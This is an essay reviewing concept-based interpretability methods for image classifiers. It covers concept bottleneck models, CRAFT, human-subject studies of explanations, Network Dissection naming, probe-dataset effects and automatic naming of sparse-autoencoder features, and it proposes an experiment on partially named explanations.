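Labelling thousands of images with concepts is expensive, so newer bottleneck models often get their concepts from a language model. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to list the features that matter most for recognising each class. It trained the concept scores to match CLIP's scores for how well each phrase fits an image, so no person had to label any concepts.

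Their model has two levels. General concepts, such as having fur and four legs, identify a dog, and more specific ones, such as black and white fur, identify a border collie. Training encourages both levels to use the same region of the image and to give compatible answers, so that the model does not label an animal both a cat and a golden retriever.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
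|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Earlier model with concepts from GPT-3 | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| Two-level model | 69.5% | 75.4% | 47.6% | 75.5% |

The two-level model is only 0.6 to 1.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, although each class may use only a small selection of the concepts. Its larger number of concepts does not alone explain its improvement over the earlier model. When Xie and colleagues gave the earlier model as many concepts as their own, its accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points on the birds and on ImageNet.

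These results largely refute the complaint that bottleneck models are too inaccurate to use. They are much weaker evidence that the concept names are right, because models built on random concepts can also be accurate. The concept labels here come from CLIP instead of people, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma.

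The lists can also include spurious cues by design. Xie and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for each class's features and also for "the things most commonly seen around" it, which for a duck would presumably include water. If a bottleneck model gives "water" a large weight, people can at least see the weight and object to it.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network instead of starting with a vocabulary, then uses vision-language models to name and score them. The method rebuilds each image's features from a few of these concepts and uses the rebuilt features to classify the image. This avoids listing concepts that the network doesn't represent, but the names are again guesses about existing features, which Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

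### A new model or the one in use

The case for a bottleneck is strongest when experts already define the classes by a short list of concepts. Radiologists grade arthritis by signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and building the knee model on ten such concepts did not reduce its accuracy. There is no similar list for classifying a hundred kinds of everyday objects.

Named concepts can also make a classifier less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues trained bird models on photographs in which each species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models still got 48% to 50% wrong. Their explanation is that a concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and therefore with many backgrounds, so the background is a poor guide to it.

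A bottleneck model does not explain a classifier that is already in use, even when it reuses most of that classifier's network. It is a different classifier, as Akash and colleagues objected. The concepts-only version for CIFAR-100 was 18 percentage points less accurate than the original, so it must have given a different answer for at least 18% of the photographs. Its explanations of those answers reveal little about why the original was right.

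In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a bottleneck to repair an existing classifier. They fit a small bottleneck model to the classifier's outputs for classes it often confuses, remove the concepts that contribute most to the mistakes, and train the original classifier to imitate the corrected outputs. The largest gain in accuracy was 2.64%. The repaired classifier still has no bottleneck, so explaining its next decision still requires finding and naming its features.

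## The view that pictures serve people better than names, and what user studies show

Once a method has found a feature, it may be better to show people several image regions that strongly activate the feature than to name it. People can then work out what the regions have in common.

Training doesn't push a network towards features that match English words, and a name can suggest more than anyone measured. *CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network classified as a shovel. The researchers trace the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", although the astronaut is wearing a spacesuit. They link ski pants to shovels because people often wear them to clear snow from a driveway. Someone who read only the name would assume that the feature detects a kind of clothing, when it might respond to any thick, padded trouser legs.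 Example patches would show more of that range, and readers could form their own idea of the concept.

Fel and colleagues don't go as far as this argument, and they use words themselves to describe their concepts in print. They admit that some concepts are hard to label and may encourage confirmation bias, but they suggest that automatic captions could help people understand the patches.

### How CRAFT finds image parts

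CRAFT explains one class at a time. It collects the images that the network assigned to the class, including misclassified ones, since the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It then takes random crops, enlarges them to full size and records each crop's activations in a late layer. A crop of a chainsaw photograph might contain only the blade, which helps separate the blade from the person holding the saw.

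The activations form a table, A, with one row per crop and one column per unit. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W describes one concept as a mixture of units, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. If one concept is the mixture (2, 0, 1) and another is (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two parts of the first and one part of the second. A person who looked at the crops might call these concepts "blade" and "tree trunk", but the method doesn't need names. Fel and colleagues looked for 25 concepts per class. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the amount of each concept that best reconstructs the image's activations.

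The crops for some concepts have no obvious common theme, possibly because the last layers merge everything that belongs to the same class. For these concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the procedure on an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers sets of five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 who worked in machine learning were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, and the other 37 were right 61% and 67% of the time. People can therefore often see what a set of crops has in common without a name, although even those who worked in machine learning were wrong 25% to 30% of the time.

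To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the class score is due to each concept, including its interactions with the others. This quantity is the total Sobol index:

index of concept i = average variance of the score when only concept i varies / total variance of the score

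These indices measure how features affect the score's variance, not their shares of the score. In the earlier mallard example, four features contributed 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Variance grows with the square of a contribution, so if the score is a simple sum, their Sobol indices are about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. An analyst who read the indices as shares would think that the last three features contributed about 17% of the score rather than 40%.

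The finished explanation shows each concept's strongest crops, its importance, and a heat map of where it occurs in a particular image.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Most groups also saw an explanation beside each of the five study images, but nobody saw explanations during the tests. The score is a ratio:

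utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

The researchers used three classifiers, each with a different pair of classes. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't separate by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the answers participants saw were wrong.

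Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on CRAFT and on ACE, an older method that clusters image segments, with 22 to 32 people for each method and task.

| What people studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of six kinds of heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
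| CRAFT crops | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT crops and concept heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's crops and heat maps predicted 94% of the answers, compared with 82% for the best heat map and 62% without explanations. This is the strongest result for pictures in any of these experiments. For the leaves, CRAFT beat the best heat map by only about one percentage point. The heat-map and no-explanation figures come from the earlier study, so Fel and colleagues compared their participants with people recruited at another time.

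CRAFT did worse on the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heat maps failed there because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. CRAFT is supposed to show what it is, yet people who used it predicted only 52% of the network's answers, against 60% for people without explanations. Crops of two similar foxes may look too much alike. A phrase such as "broad ear" might direct attention to the relevant difference, but it would help only if the network used that difference.

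CRAFT's success with the wolves doesn't show that pictures are better than names either. A patch of snow is easy to recognise, and the word "snow" might have worked just as well. Fel and colleagues don't describe any group that received concept names.

Colin and colleagues also compared each heat map's usefulness with a common measure of faithfulness, based on how quickly the class score falls as the most important pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. If the same is true of concepts, increasing their completeness may not help people understand the classifier.

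### Finding a bias in invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested picture-based concepts on a harder problem. They invented two animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. They also biased the animals' colour and block shape so that a classifier would partly rely on them. Participants had to decide which of five attributes mattered to the classifier. Leg position, colour and block shape mattered, but background and posture did not.

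Each of the 240 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and 192 remained after the researchers removed unusable responses. One group saw ordinary images of the animals, sorted into columns by the classifier's score. A second saw counterfactuals, in which an image changes gradually as the score rises or falls. The third saw concepts from a factorisation similar to CRAFT's, each shown as a row of example images with the relevant regions highlighted.

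| Explanation | All attributes | Leg position | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by score | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The concept group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Leg position clearly affected the classifier, since changing it reversed the answer in 42% of the researchers' tests. Yet fewer than half of this group said that leg position mattered, while four out of five thought that the background did.

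In written comments, 38 people said they expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. But an animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. The questions listed the five attributes by name, but participants still couldn't match the pictures to the right words. Labelling a concept "red" would have separated colour from shape, if the label was correct.

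The study is a serious objection to showing people example patches and leaving the interpretation to them, but not to pictures in general, because the two successful groups also worked from pictures. The concepts were also rather poor, with correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the class score, and a good name can't make a feature more relevant to the decision. Sixt and colleagues didn't test whether names would have helped.

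### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes, in 19 studies with 50 people each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanations.

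Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. Grad-CAM explains an existing network, while BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that compare parts of an image with patches from the training photographs. These unnamed patches, called prototypes, serve roughly the same purpose as CRAFT's crops. The table gives the results for birds.

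| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct class chosen from four, when the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation method they used. In the agreement task, ProtoPNet's patches best helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, with a gap of about 20 points, but Grad-CAM's heat maps did best in the distinction task. When the classifier was wrong, people who used Grad-CAM found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The methods explained different classifiers, so the comparison is not purely between heat maps and patches.

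Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, almost zero. For ProtoPNet, the researchers found no significant relationship. This weakens the case for letting people form their own idea of a concept, because the network can give two patches a high similarity score when a person sees little resemblance. Naming the patches would not necessarily fix this.

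*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises Kim and colleagues' test for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the activation values that the classifiers use. People might have done better with the complete explanations, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because pilot participants had found ProtoTree's full explanation overwhelming.

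In one variation, participants saw the name of an everyday object's true class, though not the names of any concepts. Their accuracy in the distinction task fell by 2.0 points with Grad-CAM and 3.6 with BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the class name led people to prefer heat maps that covered the object neatly. With 50 people per group, differences this small could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence against names.

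Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. People's preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations help them.

### Named concepts for clinicians and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used concept bottleneck models, gave people concept names and measured their decisions. Some participants could move a slider to correct a concept and see how the model's answer changed.

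In the larger experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half of the groups had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and half had one that chose it 81.3% of the time.

| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
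| Advice and named concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The percentages are the players' own rates of choosing the best move. Names improved these rates by 6.4 and 3.3 points, and the combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042). But this was a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also checks for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.084, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The players who saw names also agreed with the model more often, which is useful if the model is accurate but risky otherwise.

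According to the abstract, closer agreement brought no significant gain in accuracy. This holds for the corrections (p = 0.27) but conflicts with the result for names alone. The sliders may have been too much trouble to use, since only 23 of the 52 players who had them made any corrections.

In the medical experiment, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a model that used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". All the clinicians saw the names and could correct them, and half also saw heat maps. Accuracy was 75.0% with names alone and 81.7% with heat maps as well. With six people per group, this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests that names and pictures may work better together.

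Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 corrections changed the model's answer. The corrections generally made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. This fits the finding by Verghese and colleagues that correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse.

Clinicians agreed with the model on 81.8% of the photographs when they corrected nothing, although it was right on only 70% of them. When they made corrections, they had agreed with its first answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections help people trust a model the right amount. However, clinicians may have made corrections mainly when they already doubted the answer. Randomly assigning photographs to be corrected or left alone would settle this.

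### Linking names to places

In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues studied ways to combine names with pictures. Each of their 24 participants spent about 90 minutes with 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. The explanations used heat maps, named concepts or prototype patches, and each type came in a static version and three interactive ones.

One interactive version, the overlay, added the part names or locations that the static explanation lacked. When participants pointed at a concept name, a dot appeared on the matching part of the bird. When they pointed at a heat map or a patch, the name of the part appeared. Participants found it easier to connect regions with words with overlays than with any other version. They also preferred overlays to the static explanations, in general and for learning about birds. One participant said that overlays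 contained more information but didn't feel as if they did.

A second version had a slider that removed the less important concepts or patches, and 12 people said it made the explanations less overwhelming. A third version let people edit the bird and watch the explanation change. Many found this confusing, although six used it to understand a static concept display they had misread.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people had learned to predict a real classifier. The experiment shows that people like having names and locations together, which is a reason to test the combination properly.

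### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares names with pictures for the same features, and none varies the share of the evidence that has names.

| Study | Main comparison | Names against pictures? | Named share varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | heat maps against no explanation | no | no |
| *CRAFT* | crops against heat maps | no | no |
| Sixt and colleagues | highlighted examples against sorted images and counterfactuals | no | no |
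| Kim and colleagues | heat maps and prototype patches | no | no |
| Furby and colleagues | names against no names, and names with and without heat maps | no group had pictures alone | no, every concept had a name |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | static against interactive displays | not for the same features | no, though users could hide minor items |

The crowd-worker test by Zhou and colleagues did compare named concept maps with unnamed heat maps, but the two also showed different evidence.

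A suitable experiment would take features that all have reliable names and hide some of the names. Comparing features people could name with features they couldn't would be misleading, because the nameable features are probably also stronger and easier to recognise. The classifier's score should be an exact sum of the features' contributions, as in the network built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, so that only the names are missing from the explanations.

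Suppose a duck classifier uses five features, and the researchers have deliberately trained it to rely on water.

| Feature | Share of the score | No names | Half named, water hidden | Half named, water shown | All named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "head" | 30% | blank | "head" | blank | "head" |
| "water" | 30% | blank | blank | "water" | "water" |
| "wing" | 20% | blank | "wing" | "wing" | "wing" |
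| "bill" | 10% | blank | blank | blank | "bill" |
| "tail" | 10% | blank | blank | blank | "tail" |

The two middle groups would see the same number of names and the same named share, 50%, and would differ only in whether the names include the fault. Every group would see the same photographs and heat map for each feature, including the unnamed ones. Half of each group would also see example crops, making eight groups in all. Results from the people who see crops but no names would test the sceptics' view directly.

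Participants would first predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, as in the test by Colin and colleagues. Some of the photographs would show ducks on land. Participants would then say whether the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, and how sure they are. Each person should judge several classifiers, some with a planted fault and some without, because a person who distrusted all of them would otherwise get a perfect score.

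The experiment would be inexpensive. Individual scores in *HIVE* typically varied by about 25 percentage points around the average, so detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 98 people in each, at the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power. Kim and colleagues paid 50 people a total of $70 for a study of about seven minutes. At that rate, paying the 784 people needed for eight groups would cost roughly $1,100, or twice that for a session twice as long. Showing that crops help more when fewer features have names would take a larger sample.

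The most informative comparison would be between people who see no names and people who see "head" and "wing" but not "water". If the second group misses the fault more often, sensible names distract people from the blanks, and a partly named explanation can be worse than an unnamed one. If both groups find the fault equally often, the names do no harm, and a comparison with people who also see "water" would measure how much that one relevant name helps.

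## Whether the names match what the network responds to

Any test of partial naming needs features with reliable names, and nobody knows how many features have them. Coverage figures don't help, because they include wrong names as well as correct ones. If an annotator names all three significant activations in a photograph of a mallard but gets two wrong, the photograph still counts as completely covered.

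Wrong names would be a problem for all four views. "Eye, 60%; unexplained, 40%" misleads if the feature responds to any dark round spot. A completeness score stays the same whatever people call the concepts, and a bottleneck model can score "curved beak" by recognising the whole bird. People who prefer pictures would have another reason to leave names out. The annotators in the bird study often disagreed over words, but agreement wouldn't have shown that the names were right, since five people can make the same wrong guess.

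### Naming by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues named the units of a network in *Network Dissection* (2017) by comparing the units' activation maps with outlines people had drawn around things in photographs. The outlines came from Broden, the collection that Zhou and colleagues later used for their scene explanations. Broden has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes.

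For each unit, the method finds the strength that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and marks those positions. It then compares the marked area with the outlines of every concept:

overlap score = area in both / area in either

The areas are summed over all images with labels of the relevant type. The unit takes the name of the highest-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04, and otherwise gets no name.

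A threshold of 0.04 is easy to reach for some concepts and too strict for others. If a unit's marked area and the outlined wheels are equally large, an overlap of about 8% of either area is enough to name the unit a "wheel" detector. But suppose sky fills 15% of the total image area and a unit responds only to sky. Because the method marks only 0.5% of positions, the unit's score can't be much higher than 0.5/15, or 0.033, so it stays unnamed even though it detects sky perfectly.

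A unit can also go without a name because Broden has no label for what it detects, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes the nearest available label is too specific. The method named one unit "crosswalk", while a person who looked at it called it "horizontal lines". An analyst who trusted the first name would not expect the unit to respond to window blinds, which also have horizontal lines.

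Bau and colleagues checked the names by showing people the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit and asking whether the name described most of them. They checked only units that people had been able to interpret, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones.

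The raters therefore confirmed a name for about 138 of the 256 units in the last layer. If an explanation uses two named features, and each name independently has a 71% chance of being right, both names are right only about half the time.

Another experiment shows that a network can stay just as accurate when its units match far fewer named concepts. Bau and colleagues replaced each unit in the layer with a random mixture of all the layer's units, without losing any information. The network could classify exactly as well as before, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The mixed units would also have been as complete as the originals.

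### One network, two sets of names

Network Dissection takes its names from a *probe dataset*, a separate set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by explaining the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20K and Pascal. Of the 123 units they named with both, 60 received very different names. The table shows some of the units, including two with related names.

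| Unit | Name from ADE20K | Name from Pascal | Overlap score in ADE20K | Overlap score in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "plant" | "potted plant" | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | "runway" | "airplane" | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 384 | "washer" | "bicycle" | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 239 | "pool table" | "horse" | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | "tent" | "bus" | 0.042 | 0.279 |

All ten names pass the 0.04 threshold, so an analyst with only one of the datasets would have no reason to doubt them. Unit 384 might respond to large circles, which would explain both the washing machine and the bicycle. But both datasets label only objects and parts, so neither has the label "circle". Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such units respond to both things they are named after. Most of them probably don't, since the name from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 in the other.

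Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The researchers produced these explanations by fitting a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. The main evidence for "hockey arena" was "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The explanation for a cornfield relied on "field" and "plant" with one dataset and on "tire" and "dog" with the other.

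TCAV's concept directions also varied with the dataset used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found directions for 32 concepts in each of two datasets and compared each concept's two directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was about 0.08, although each direction was good at detecting its concept in its own dataset. An analyst therefore can't treat "the direction for rock" as a fixed property of the network. The low average doesn't prove that one of the two directions is wrong, because different directions can pick out the same images.

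Part of the reason is probably that the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K ones, so "dog" has far more chances in Pascal to coincide with something the classifier does. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, and recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. They admit this is hard because very few large datasets have concept labels. "Sheep" in the topiary garden and "airplane" in the crosswalk both came from Broden, and might not have appeared with a different dataset.

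### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Saying that a classifier recognised a bathroom by its bathtub assumes that the classifier can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a simple detector for each concept on features from a standard network. They measured each detector's average precision, which is high when the detector ranks images with the concept above images without it, and adjusted it to make common and rare concepts comparable.

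Concepts were much harder to recognise than classes. The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The researchers also looked at the five most important concepts in Zhou and colleagues' explanations of ten scenes. For every scene, at least one of the five was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8%, "countertop" 12.6%, "bathtub" 11.1% and "screen door" 9.6%.

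Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept can correctly explain a class only if it is easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A bathroom could therefore be easier to recognise than any of its fixtures, even if the network relies on those fixtures to recognise it.

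The comparison also favours the classes because the scene classifier learned from 1.6 million photographs, about 4,400 per class, while Broden includes concepts with as few as ten images. Some of the scores may be low only because the detectors had too few examples.

A low score is still a good reason to doubt a name, whatever its cause. If a detector can hardly find screen doors, its direction for "screen door" isn't trustworthy, and the share of the class score attributed to that direction could be due to something else.

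### How many names people can use

In the third part of the study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the display used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

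| What people saw | Time per photograph | Concepts present that people ticked | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest from their ticks. The researchers chose photographs for which correct ticks would always give the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. People missed more than a quarter of the concepts even with eight to check, and recognition mistakes lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

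Concepts gave almost no advantage over example images. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 31 people, and individual scores varied so much that a 4.8-point difference could easily be chance. The result somewhat supports those who prefer pictures, although the pictures here represented whole classes rather than single concepts.

After seeing how often explanations of each size matched the model, participants also chose how many concepts they would prefer. Of the participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these preferences.

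The evidence for a limit of 32 concepts is thin. Participants never tried to recognise 64 concepts, so the study doesn't show what happens above 32. As the number of concepts rose to 32, participants got steadily worse at recognising them but predicted the model's answer about equally well. The limit mainly reflects the preferences of people who knew little about machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept more complexity in return for accuracy.

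If people can use only about 32 concepts, they probably can't use a complete explanation of a large classifier. Yeh and colleagues ended up with 53 concepts for only 50 kinds of animal, and even with 527 phrases, a bottleneck model did not match the original network on CIFAR-100.

The conflict is less severe for a single photograph, because a long vocabulary can produce short explanations. The bird study found only about two significant activations per photograph, and a reader can manage a few names even if they come from a list of 5,000. The task in the human study was also harder than reading an ordinary explanation, which would already list the concepts the method had found.

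Someone who wants to know how the classifier decides in general still has to read the full rule, which can be long. Ramaswamy and colleagues print a rule for "bedroom" that adds or subtracts points for 37 concepts, including 4.2 for a bed, minus 1.5 for a coffee table and 1.3 for sky, which has no obvious connection to bedrooms. A long vocabulary also requires a source for the names, and checking 5,000 of them by hand is a lot of work.

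### Names written by machines

*Sparse autoencoders* have made the vocabulary much longer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier of 70 aircraft families. The classifier's last stage divides a picture into 49 positions and describes each with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns each set of 768 numbers into the strengths of 8,192 features, most of which should be zero or close to it, and then tries to recover the original numbers. Training minimises:

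loss = reconstruction error + 0.01 × average feature strength

The second term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. This is meant to make each feature represent a single recognisable thing, because the autoencoder can no longer describe an engine by combining small amounts of many features.

The reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but the features did not all fit simple names. Sharma looked at the 50 patches that most strongly activated each of the 100 strongest features and described eight of the clearer ones. One responds mainly to rear landing gear, but sometimes to the area around the engine, and all 50 of its patches come from Boeing 737s. The name "landing gear" would omit the engines and the restriction to one aircraft family. This is a small study by one person. Sharma deliberately chose features that were easy to interpret, so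 the rest are probably harder to name.

When there are thousands of features to name, researchers usually have a vision-language model do it. The model receives the images that most strongly activate a feature and writes a phrase for what they have in common. The annotators in the bird study could leave a map unnamed, and often did, but a model asked for a phrase will nearly always produce one. The share of features with names can therefore approach 100% even if many of the names are wrong.

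*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a quality check can reduce the number of named features. The researchers studied an autoencoder for the vision part of Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and found 7,690 features that were ever active. They used three methods to generate candidate names for each feature and chose the best name. They then discarded features that failed either of two tests, which left about 5,000, or 65%.

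One of the tests was also quite lenient. A segmentation program marked the regions of an image that matched the name, and their overlap score with the feature's activation map had to reach 0.2. Two areas of equal size reach that score if a third of each overlaps the other.

### Steering a feature on a blank image

Naming features from example images can produce the wrong name. If a feature responds to twigs and most twigs in the examples have a bird on them, the model may name the feature after the bird. To avoid this, Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a plain white image and added one feature's direction to the activations at every position, a technique called steering. They then prompted the model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, any content in the description should come from the added feature.

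For one feature, the example images produced the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering the feature produced a description of dense, thin branches with small dark berries.

To see how common such mistakes were, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' names differed most in how well they matched the activation maps. Steering often gave a background name that fitted the map well. When the vision-language model saw the example images with a heat map on top, it gave 125 of these features the name of an animal instead. That number fell to 23 when the researchers hid everything outside the active region. These figures aren't general error rates, because the researchers picked features on which the methods disagreed. But naming the animal instead of the background would mislead anyone looking for spurious cues, since a classifier that relies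 on branches would appear to rely on birds.

Steering was still worse overall than showing example images with heat maps. In another test, an image generator drew pictures of each name, and the researchers measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give 50%. For Gemma 3, steering scored 67.5%, example images with heat maps scored 79.1%, and steering the feature while showing the examples scored 83.8%.

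This test may overrate names derived from example images. A generated picture of a bird on a branch contains a branch, so it activates a branch feature even though the name is wrong. The combined method also kept most of the mistakes, producing 116 animal names compared with 125 from example images alone.

Example images show what makes a feature respond, while steering shows what the language model outputs when the feature is strong. An analyst would want both, and Ferrando and colleagues found that names from example images were generally better when steering had independently produced a similar name. However, steering needs a language model that can take the network's activations as input, which an ordinary bird classifier doesn't have.

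### Predicting a feature's activity from its name

If a name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict where the feature will respond. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turned this idea into an automatic test for vision features, which they adapted from work on language models:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches and have a captioning model describe every patch.
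2. Take five images that strongly activate the feature. Give a language model the captions and the feature's activation on each patch, from 0 to 10, and ask what the active patches have in common. The answer is the name.
3. Take ten new images, five that strongly activate the feature and five at random. Give a language model the name and the captions, and ask it to predict the activation on each of the 160 patches.
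4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The result is the autointerpretability score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are useless. In these experiments, the same Gemma model wrote the names and made the predictions, using the captions but not the pictures.

One published example is a feature from a set of bird photographs. Gemma named it green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass, and the name predicted the feature's activations well, with a score of 0.76. But a patch captioned as blue sky had an activation of 6, the same as one of the leaves and higher than a patch of grass. If the caption was correct, the feature also responds to sky, and the name omits something an analyst would want to know. The feature may actually detect whatever surrounds the bird.

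Most features scored much lower. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three autoencoder designs on three vision networks and three image collections. Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Even at 0.43, the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in the activations. Yet the autoencoders' reconstructions preserved between 89% and 99% of the variation in the original activations, so accurate reconstruction did not indicate that the names were accurate.

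These averages cover at most 200 of the 12,288 features in each dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues chose the features with the highest average activation among those that responded often enough. The test therefore provides little evidence about the other 98%.

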